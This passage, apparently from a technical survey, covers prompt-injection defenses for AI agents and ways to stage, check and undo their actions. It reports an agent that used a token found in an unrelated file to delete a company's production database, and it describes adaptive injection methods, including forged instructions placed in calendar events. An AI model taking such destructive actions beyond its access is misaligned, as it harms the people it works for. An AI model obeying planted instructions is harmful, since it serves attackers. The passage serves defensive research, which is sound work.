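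k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the questions. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

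Panels can still be useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. In *SynthAVE*, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than every individual judge. Voting also protects against a single bad member. When Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs into every possible group of three, majority voting reduced average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. One program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. But when two members shared a mistake, they outvoted the third, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million inputs.

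When several reviewers check a dangerous action, one objection can be enough to block it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and block 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If two must agree to block an action, they miss 2.8% of dangerous actions and block 0.03% of harmless ones. If any one of them can block it, they miss 0.1% of dangerous actions and block 3.0% of harmless ones. A single veto makes sense for a large payment, which a person can approve later, but it would interrupt routine work too often. The two rules differ less when the reviewers' errors are correlated.

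Developers can estimate how correlated two reviewers' errors are by giving both the same dangerous actions and counting the ones both miss, but this takes many examples. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions contains only 52. If each reviewer missed 10% of them, they would share about 0.5 misses on average if their errors were independent and about 3 if the correlation were 0.5, a difference too small to detect reliably. The problem is worse for systems that must almost never fail. For these, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

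## Do the checks withstand adaptive attackers?

Most published attack success rates come from fixed sets of attacks, which aren't adapted to each defense. A real attacker can notice that an injection failed, for example because no money arrived, and try a different one. If a checker has a blind spot, or two reviewers share one, an attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the average miss rate is no longer a good guide to the risk.

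In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Most of the defenses reworded the prompt, retrained the model or filtered its input. Checks on actions might resist adaptive attacks better, because the attacker must both sway the agent and get the resulting action approved.

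### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on ten defenses. In the adaptive test, a language model had six rounds to improve each injection. After each round it received only the attack's success rate, and it was not told which defense was in use. The table shows attack success on AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
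|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan, filters text | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A filter can score well on a fixed set of attacks by recognizing their usual wording, but it loses that advantage when the wording changes. DRIFT's attack success rate more than doubled but stayed fairly low. Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL's design gives it some protection, since rewording an injection does not change where an account number came from. CaMeL also lost the most utility in the absence of attacks on four of the five models tested.

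A low attack success rate can also be due to the model, as in the *Trident* tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Here, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense.

Adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones in other tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defenses was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

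The newest of these tests, from Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, converts existing benchmarks of agents' abilities into security tests. An attacking model has up to twelve rounds to improve each injection. These are some of the results with DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Defense | Attack success, personal assistant | Clean utility, personal assistant | Attack success, customer service | Clean utility, customer service |
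|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | – | – |

None of the eight defenses tested was both secure and useful. CaMeL's score of zero is partly due to trouble delivering the injections to it, and it could not run with the simulated customers. DRIFT's result here is much worse than the 1.4% its designers measured on AgentDojo, but the tasks and the model also differ. AutoDojo allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps both the same.

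### What a fair test needs

A fair test should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, because many research defenses are public and companies describe their products' reviewers in some detail. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In Progent, code checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. With a small open model as the agent, standard injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An injection aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

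That is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers used only one handwritten template, and they suspect the wording meant for the rule-writing model made the injection less persuasive to the agent. A better attacker might find wording that works on both.

Tests should also let the attacker keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where the attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates rise more slowly, presumably because some environments are much harder to attack than others.

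Safeguards do not necessarily stop attack success from rising with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, working through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, however, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Newer models resist better, but testing each scenario only once would still miss increases like the one in the graphical interface.

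When an attacker gets repeated attempts, the success rate can differ greatly depending on whether a test counts attacks or environments. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment against Opus 4.5 in a browser, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher, and that share matters more to users because a single successful attack can be enough to empty an account.

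A fair test also has to measure harm. In MetaPI, an attack that targets a tool call counts as successful once the agent requests the call, even if the call never runs. That could overstate the danger for a system that blocks calls before they take effect. An attack success rate gives the same weight to posting an unwanted link as to emptying a bank account. A more useful test of a checker would report which harmful actions took effect, how much damage they did and whether anyone could undo it.

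A failed attack may still only mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which trains a model to resist injections, describes an attempt to optimize attacks against several defenses. In most configurations the optimizer's score stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from, and *RAISED* rightly does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. Results also depend on which model writes the attacks. In MetaPI's personal-assistant tasks, a GPT attacker had a success rate of only 29% because it refused to write injections, while three other models reached at least 50%.

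### SIEVE against an attacker that knows its rules

Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE against a well-informed attacker, the model Kimi K2.6, which could rewrite the injection in each of AgentLure's 320 attacks once. For each attack, the model received the user's task, the original injection and its goal, SIEVE's scoring rules and decision threshold, and a record of how SIEVE had judged the original. It could change only the injection's wording, not its location, the action it was meant to trigger, or that action's key arguments.

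| Measure | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 5.94% | 7.5% |
| Attack success, worst attack type | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| Utility under attack | 43.8% | 38.4% |

Attacks succeeded in 24 cases, up from 19, a difference small enough to be chance. The agent completed about 17 fewer user tasks, which is a larger effect. The rewriting would therefore have been more useful to someone who only wanted to disrupt the agent's work than to someone trying to steal money.

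SIEVE's attacker had only one attempt, which is a weak test because the attacker never found out whether its rewrite worked. In MetaPI, attacks improved over the first few rounds before leveling off. SIEVE's attacker also had to pursue the goal the benchmark assigned, whereas a real attacker could pick an easier one.

Another limitation is that the tests used a language model in place of the user. SIEVE prompts the user in uncertain cases, and the model answered these prompts given only the original request. A person who has already approved dozens of prompts might say yes more readily.

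AutoDojo's attacker, by contrast, could learn from six rounds but did not know the defense. A stronger test of SIEVE would use an attacker that knows the defense and can learn from repeated rounds.

### When the attacker replaces the instructions

Liang and colleagues also inspected all 19 original attacks that had succeeded against SIEVE. In every one, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described in an outside source, such as an email, a calendar event, a skill, a workflow or a document. The attacker had replaced the entire description, so the real instructions appeared nowhere in the agent's record.

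In one case, the user asks the agent to complete the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The event's description now contains an instruction to give an outsider edit access to a budget file. The event is the one the user named, and nothing in the record contradicts its description. SIEVE's reviewing model treats the instruction as delegated by the user and approves the sharing.

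A cleverer reviewer with the same record would face the same problem, because its verdict can depend only on the proposed action and the record. If a colleague could plausibly have written the same instruction, the genuine event and the forged one would lead to the same action and the same record. The reviewer could then block the theft only by also blocking the colleague's request. Asking the user might not help, since the user may not know what the event originally said.

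Delegation increases the risk from ordinary injections too. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything. Others leave out details, such as an amount and payee that the agent has to find in a bill. The most open requests, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, leave the action itself to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the most open requests, compared with at most 63.9% for the other kinds. With PIGuard as the defense, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of cases with the most open requests and 17.3% of those with fully specified ones.

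DRIFT and Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request. But for many of the most open-ended requests, they limited the agent to read-only tools, which blocks the changes the user wanted as well as any an attacker wants.

To allow those changes safely, a checker needs evidence from outside the record, which Liang and colleagues call an external trust anchor. The verdict then becomes V(a, H, s), where s is something the attacker cannot forge, such as a verified record of who wrote the instructions. For the budget file, the calendar service could report which account last edited the event. An electricity company could digitally sign its bills, as Weng and colleagues propose, or code could look up the account in a list of verified payees. The agent's software could compare a skill with the version the user approved.

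Even when the author is known, someone still has to decide what that author may control. Wang, Xiang and colleagues offer a helpful rule in MetaPI. The owner of a source may supply facts and make decisions that belong to that owner. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications, but may not instruct the agent to hire them or claim that the personnel department has approved it. A company may set the amount on its own bill, so MetaPI counts a change to that amount as prompt injection if an unrelated email causes it, but not if the company makes it.

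By this rule, the service fee in the bill with two payees might be legitimate if the electricity company added it, but it would be an attack if anyone else did. The bill's text cannot show who added it. Authenticating the bill would not prevent the real company from overcharging, and the user would have to dispute such a charge.

Authentication also moves some of the risk elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues point out that any system that tracks provenance depends on its first labels being right. Most such systems trust whatever the user types, so they would also trust a stranger's text that the user pastes in. Similarly, a message from a colleague's stolen account would carry the colleague's verified name.

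### No successes in 720 runs

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were publicly available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times per model. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

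| Model | Attack success with the product's reviewer | Attack success with permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% average in the last column covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 runs. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, and the zeros are mainly evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 runs with full access and 42 with the reviewer, which suggests that the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

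The test was only partly adaptive, because the attacks came from a search against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody revised them for the systems in the table. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both products to a browser, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so its success rate may have changed.

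Zero successes are also compatible with a success rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the n runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If all 720 runs are independent, the bound is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same injection in the same setting, so they will tend to have the same result. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is about 4%. The right bound for each model is probably between the two.

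Both bounds apply only to single attempts at attacks like those in the test. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

Other tests suggest that adaptation matters even for recent models. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues optimized attacks in MetaPI's personal-assistant tasks, more than 20% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three models with a zero in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. The two results do not contradict each other, because the agent in MetaPI had no auto mode and MetaPI counts requested calls. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that attackers given 15 attempts had a 2.0% success rate in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

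Some attacks on coding agents work without prompt injection, so they don't rely on the agent following planted instructions. According to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in August 2026 that one such attack succeeded against auto mode with Opus 5 in 80% of his own runs.

Willison wants more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result. He also agrees with Rehberger that anyone who might attract a determined attacker should run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. An attacker who gets past the reviewer can then steal or damage much less.

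## How can actions be staged and undone?

A check that runs after an action takes effect can detect damage but not prevent it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups attached to it.

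Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24 and reports that the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The article cautions against treating this statement as a real confession, because models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation.

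Railway restored PocketOS's database from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting PocketOS's founder. The same deletion would have been easy to reverse from Railway's dashboard, which waited 48 hours before removing a volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the programming interface the agent used removed volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through this interface now also wait 48 hours, so a mistaken deletion that nobody foresaw can be undone if someone notices it within two days.

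### Which effects can wait

Suppose an agent arranges a work trip. It edits an itinerary file, books a refundable flight and emails the itinerary to a client. A system that wants to check the whole task before it becomes final can treat each effect differently:

| Effect | When the agent calls the tool | If the check passes | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | The system keeps the change in a private copy | It updates the real file | It discards the copy |
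| Refundable flight | The system books it and records how to cancel | It keeps the booking | It cancels, perhaps for a fee |
| Email | The system holds it in a queue | It sends the email | It deletes the email from the queue |

The system stages the file edit and the email, so neither has an outside effect until the check is complete. If an agent has already changed the real file, the system may be able to roll it back, which means restoring the exact earlier state. It can't roll back the flight booking, because it doesn't control the airline's records. It can only compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the earlier one. Compensation can cost money or fail, and other people may already have seen or acted on the booking. Staging is the only protection for the email, because nobody can reliably unsend one.

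Staging everything would be safest, but the agent sometimes needs the result of an action to continue. If an email has to include an airline's confirmation number, the agent must book the flight before it can finish the email.

Retrying a request can also repeat the action. Suppose an airline books a flight but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error, tries again and buys a second ticket. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the software attaches to the request and reuses for every retry. If the airline has already processed a request with that label, it returns the first result instead of booking again. This works only if the airline's system, or some component in front of it, keeps track of the labels.

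### Cordon checks the task as a whole

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) is a system that stages an entire task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something harmful. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key. It summarizes the logs, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step is routine, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

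Cordon lets the agent work through all the steps before any of them takes effect. File changes go into "shadow state", a private copy that the agent can read and edit as if it were the real workspace. Outgoing messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results came from which, so it can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the logs, even if the summary rewords them. It then applies a rule to the whole group of actions, called a transaction:

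commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E is its external effects, and W and D are its file writes and deletions. Cₜ combines the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the current policy. Cordon may commit only if the transaction is valid under all three, every external effect is still in the outbox, and it can still reverse every local change. Cₜ describes the moment of commit, so a permission the user withdraws while the agent is working no longer counts.

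For the trip, Cordon would keep both the flight booking and the email in the outbox. The airline would receive nothing before the check, so the email couldn't include a confirmation number.

Before it commits, Cordon writes a list of everything it is about to change. If the computer crashes during the commit, Cordon can use the list to finish the file changes or reverse them. If an external action may already have happened, such as sending an email, Cordon doesn't repeat it without evidence that the first attempt failed. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon leaves the case to a person.

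Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The risks included leaking secrets, changing sensitive files and deleting large numbers of files. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon caught all 45 before commit. In one, a cleanup command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to change, so a sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon checked the full set of staged deletions and stopped them because there were more than the policy permitted.

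This comparison favors Cordon because the same team wrote the workflows and the risks match what Cordon records. The team also tested each of the nine types of existing defense on only five workflows, so the 14 successes don't measure what several defenses could do together. The tests included no adaptive attacker. When Cordon caught a risky action, it often requested approval. In the timing tests, it made 36 to 45 requests across the 45 workflows, so the outcome still depended on the answers.

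Cordon seems to interfere little with harmless tasks. On a subset of one standard benchmark, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of another, it completed every task with or without Cordon. On the risky workflows, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted everything and fell to 23.6 seconds when the approver refused. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon ending unsafe runs early. That can't fully explain Cordon's lower token use, because runs used the fewest tokens when the approver accepted everything.

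Cordon's rollback was also tested separately, by running a bad step, undoing it and checking whether the task could continue. The comparison was with Git, the version-control program many developers would use for this.

| Method | Time to undo | Time including the failed step and final check | Leftover differences (median) | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
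| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore command left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command removed most of them but didn't repair changed file permissions. Cordon undoes changes more completely, but it does much of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong and took longer overall.

Cordon can reverse only actions that pass through it. It cannot reverse a tool's hidden side effects, which it either blocks or records for later review. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway from the command line. Cordon's sandbox blocks commands from accessing the network by default, so that request would probably have failed unless someone had added Railway to the list of permitted sites.

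### Atomix waits for earlier work to finish

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, a system first released in February 2026, let reversible actions run immediately and hold back only what they have to. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that declares what kind of effect the tool has, which resources it touches and how to reverse it. The trip then goes as follows:

1. The agent edits the itinerary. Atomix stores the edit and reports that it is staged.
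2. The agent books the flight. Atomix passes the request to the airline, returns the real confirmation number and records how to cancel.
3. The agent writes the email. Atomix keeps it and reports that it is in the queue.
4. The software running the agent seals the transaction, after which nothing can join it.
5. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. It also tests whether anything the agent read has changed.
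6. An optional checker judges the whole transaction.

If the transaction commits, Atomix updates the file, keeps the booking and sends the email. If the checker finds that the email is addressed to the wrong client, the transaction aborts and Atomix works backwards, deleting the unsent email, cancelling the flight and discarding the edit. If the airline refuses to cancel, Atomix marks the outcome as unresolved and tells the operator.

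Mohammadi and colleagues use "commit" for the final settlement, but the airline already receives the booking in step 2. The checker in step 6 can trigger a cancellation but can't prevent the booking. A nonrefundable ticket would therefore need a separate check before step 2, or Atomix would have to hold the purchase back, as it does the email.

The waiting in step 5 follows a simple rule. Each transaction T gets a number, e(T), that fixes its place in the order, and R(T) is the set of resources it reads or changes. T may commit only if

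frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

The frontier of a resource r reaches a given number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has committed or aborted. If a second agent had already started changing the travel dates in the itinerary, Atomix would wait for that agent to finish, detect that the file had changed since the first agent read it, and abort the first transaction so that the first agent could retry with the new dates. Without this rule, the client could receive the old dates.

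Deciding when an action may go ahead is separate from deciding whether it should. In one test, Atomix committed all 22 transactions that made no sense for the task when it ran on its own, but none when it ran with the optional checker.

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail at random in a simulated retail service run by GPT-4.1. Some calls failed before the tool acted, and others failed after it acted but before the reply arrived. Some calls arrived twice. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes.

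| Recovery method | No faults | Faults in 10% of calls | Faults in 30% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Compensation alone | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| None | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The first column comes from only ten tasks and the others from 30, so Atomix's apparent improvement when faults occur is probably chance. Its lead over replay may also be chance. In a larger comparison of 114 trials with faults in 10% of calls, Atomix succeeded in 58.8% and replay in 53.5%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

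Atomix has a clearer advantage with effects that can't be undone. In 500 trials, the agent tried to send an email in a transaction that later had to abort. Atomix sent none of these emails, replay sent 200 and compensation alone sent 400. An older method, which needs custom code to reserve, confirm and cancel each action, also sent none. Every method delivered the 500 emails that should have been sent. These totals depend on the mix of causes of aborts in the test, because for each cause a method sent either all of the emails or none. Compensation alone, for example, sent them for four of the five causes.

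Atomix also supports agents that run several plans and keep the best one, whereas VIGIL compares candidate paths before running any of them. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, the rejected plans left no emails, files or database changes behind.

All of this depends on accurate adapters. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. When adapters listed too few of the resources a tool touched, 66 of 200 trials produced conflicting changes. Listing too many resources is safer, because it only makes agents wait unnecessarily.

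No system like Atomix can prevent every partial failure. If a transaction contains two emails, Atomix has to send one first, and the second may then fail. Only the services that receive the actions could prevent this, by coordinating to accept all of them or none.

Atomix adds only about 7 microseconds per step, while a typical tool call takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds. When four agents worked on the same order, Atomix prevented the roughly five conflicts per run that occurred when software locked the order only during each call. Locking the order for the whole workflow also prevented these conflicts, but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. In a test that combined conflicts, faults and emails, three of the older methods did about as well as Atomix, although each had a drawback such as longer waits or more code per tool. The prototype runs in a single process, so nobody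 has yet shown that it works across many machines.

### What database guarantees mean for an agent

Cordon and Atomix both borrow from database transactions, which offer four guarantees known by the acronym ACID. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, published in August 2026, work out what each would mean for an agent:

| Guarantee | In a database | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All changes in a transaction take effect, or none do | The same, but the system may have to compensate for external actions |
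| Consistency | The data obey the declared rules | The outcome fits the task, the constraints and the evidence, even if the agent reasons differently each time |
| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other | Other agents and failed attempts don't contaminate the agent's files, memory or prompts |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | The evidence and history survive too, outside the model's temporary context |

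Consistency is the hardest property to carry over from databases. A database can test whether an account balance is negative, but no simple rule can establish that an analysis answers the user's question. Sun and colleagues' system, ACID-Agent, relies on several imperfect signals. It checks for execution errors, has a language model review the work, and uses a small model to measure how much more likely the agent's code becomes when the evidence is added to the small model's input. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, and the agent tries again.

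Isolation matters for rollback because undoing an action's effects doesn't remove the action from the agent's memory. If a flight booking is undone but its confirmation stays in the agent's history, the agent may still book a hotel for the trip. ACID-Agent removes failed steps from both the workspace and the agent's memory. Without this removal, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% in one of the six subject areas of KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 data-analysis tasks.

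Across the benchmark, ACID-Agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same Qwen model. With GLM-5.2, the gap was smaller, with scores of 77.4% and 74.2%, at about five times the cost. ACID-Agent takes more than twice as many coding steps, which might explain part of its lead. But three runs of Claude Code combined by majority vote used more tokens and scored 75.2% in the subject area where ACID-Agent scored 90.0%. The benchmark involves analyzing files, with no bookings or emails, so these results support isolating failed steps but don't test compensation.

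### When something changes after the check

A checker's verdict applies to the action and the state of the world when the check was made. While a person reads an approval prompt, another program may edit the file that the agent is about to change, or an airline may raise the fare that the agent is about to book. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this flaw specifically in language-model agents. It found that 56 of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls were potentially vulnerable, because a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was unchanged. The count does not measure how many attacks would succeed. A later survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites follow-on work that found exploitable cases in ten open-source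 browser agents, since a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the flaws in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. Merging two calls into one tool worked better, cutting the average gap between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks. All three together lowered the share of runs with a flaw from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

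Merging calls also makes it harder to verify actions before they take effect. If reading a bill and paying it become a single step, no checker can look at the bill before the payment goes out.

The action can also differ from the one someone approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws that three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval was valid until something changed, such as the contents of a script. Rechecking the surrounding facts would help with those five, but the other 12 call for comparing the action with the approval.

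### Tying the approval to the exact action

A click or a log entry alone doesn't establish what a person approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the approval a record that software can check. When a reviewer approves a code change, for example, the record contains a hash of that change, a short fingerprint that would differ if a single character were altered. It also identifies the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the policy in force and the steps that led to the request. Just before the change goes live, a separate program called a commit adapter compares the record with what is about to happen, and refuses to proceed if anything differs. The adapter also uses the record to derive an idempotency key, which identifies repeated requests as the same action, so a retry can't turn one approval into two actions.

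Only the adapter may hold the credential for the final action. PocketOS's setup failed to meet this condition because the agent could read a token that gave it full access. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents can usually access the user's own credentials when running commands, so an agent could bypass the adapter. They reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that such records are feasible but not that they prevent harm in a working product.

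*From Approval to Execution* (2026) gives the same advice, to "bind the action that will be consumed", based on controlled tests in which five such controls prevented all 60 attempts to exceed an approval.

### Checking again at the last moment

An action that exactly matches its approval can still be wrong to carry out if conditions have changed since the approval. The simplest recheck is to see whether the relevant record has a new version number, but this also flags many harmless changes. For example, if an agent wants to publish a dataset, a new audit log entry and a failed quality test both produce a new version number, but only the failed test should stop publication.

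In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several checks on 16 kinds of database operation, forcing a change between the check and the write.

| What the system checks | Harmless changes that block the action | Decisions that led to an unsafe write |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 45.5% |
| The safety conditions, in a separate step before the write | – | 45.5% |
| Whether anything in the system has changed, as part of the write | 100% | 0% |
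| Whether this record has changed, as part of the write | 80% | 0% |
| The safety conditions, as part of the write | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows that checking before writing was no better than not checking at all when a change landed between the check and the write. In the last row, the conditions are the same, but the database tests them in the same operation as the write, as in "publish this dataset if it has passed its quality test". This took 0.19 milliseconds.

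Testing conditions directly works only for the conditions someone has listed. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, all five got through. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) recommends reporting, for any such check, both the share of invalid actions that commit and the share of valid actions that commit.

If a system relies on version numbers, it should record them itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some small models often wrote a different number from the one they had read, and that number sometimes happened to match the new version. When the system used its own records for the same proposals, there were no unsafe writes.

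An approval can also become invalid before the action takes effect. If a manager withdraws permission for a software release, the files and their version numbers don't change, so a check of those alone will still pass. Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, therefore requires one complete justification at the moment of commit, including a still-valid approval for that exact action and current values for the facts that justify it.

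CommitGate requires an action's approval and its supporting evidence to come from the same justification. For example, a manager might approve a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second approval covers the new version, but the manager withdraws it. A check that looked at approval and evidence separately could find that the first approval is still live and that evidence from the second matches the current version. It would then allow a change to version 8 that nobody currently approves.

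In coding tasks with three recent models, a service that checked only the files accepted all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn, while a protected service accepted none. The protection added less than a millisecond of delay on average. Notifying agents of the change in time also prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead.

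For full protection, the service that carries out the action must do the final check as part of the same operation. A company can arrange this for its own database, but an airline or email provider usually offers no way to make an action conditional on a customer's internal approvals. In those cases, the agent's software can at best check immediately before it sends the request.

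## Does checking stop errors from spreading?

Most of the checks described so far judge one action at a time, but in a long task, much of the information behind an action comes from earlier steps. Suppose an agent copies the wrong customer number from an electricity bill into its notes. A second agent reads the notes and pays under that number, and a third marks the bill as settled. The payment matches the notes and the record matches the payment, so a checker that compares each action only with its immediate input would approve both. This is a cascading error, a mistake that later steps or other agents take as correct and build on. An agent's output can also become another agent's instruction, which is harder to question than a fact because the second agent may have no other account of what the user wants.

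Errors can also fade as they pass along a chain of agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) scores the false content in each agent's output and calculates an amplification factor, which is below 1 when errors shrink on balance and above 1 when they grow. To find out whether a particular error spreads, researchers can plant it and compare the result with a normal run, as *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) does. In that study, a model grades each output separately, with instructions not to assume that the planted change had any effect.

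### How small errors add up

If each step has an independent chance ε of going wrong, the chance that all n steps go right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, a 100-step run finishes without an error 37% of the time. If a checker catches 90% of the errors and the agent corrects each one caught, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and 90% of 100-step runs finish without an error. With the checker, the agent could take about 1,000 steps before its chance of a perfect run fell to 37%.

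This calculation assumes that corrections always work and that the checker never stops a correct step. Without those assumptions, the chance of a perfect run is

[(1 − ε)(1 − f(1 − g)) + εcr]ⁿ,

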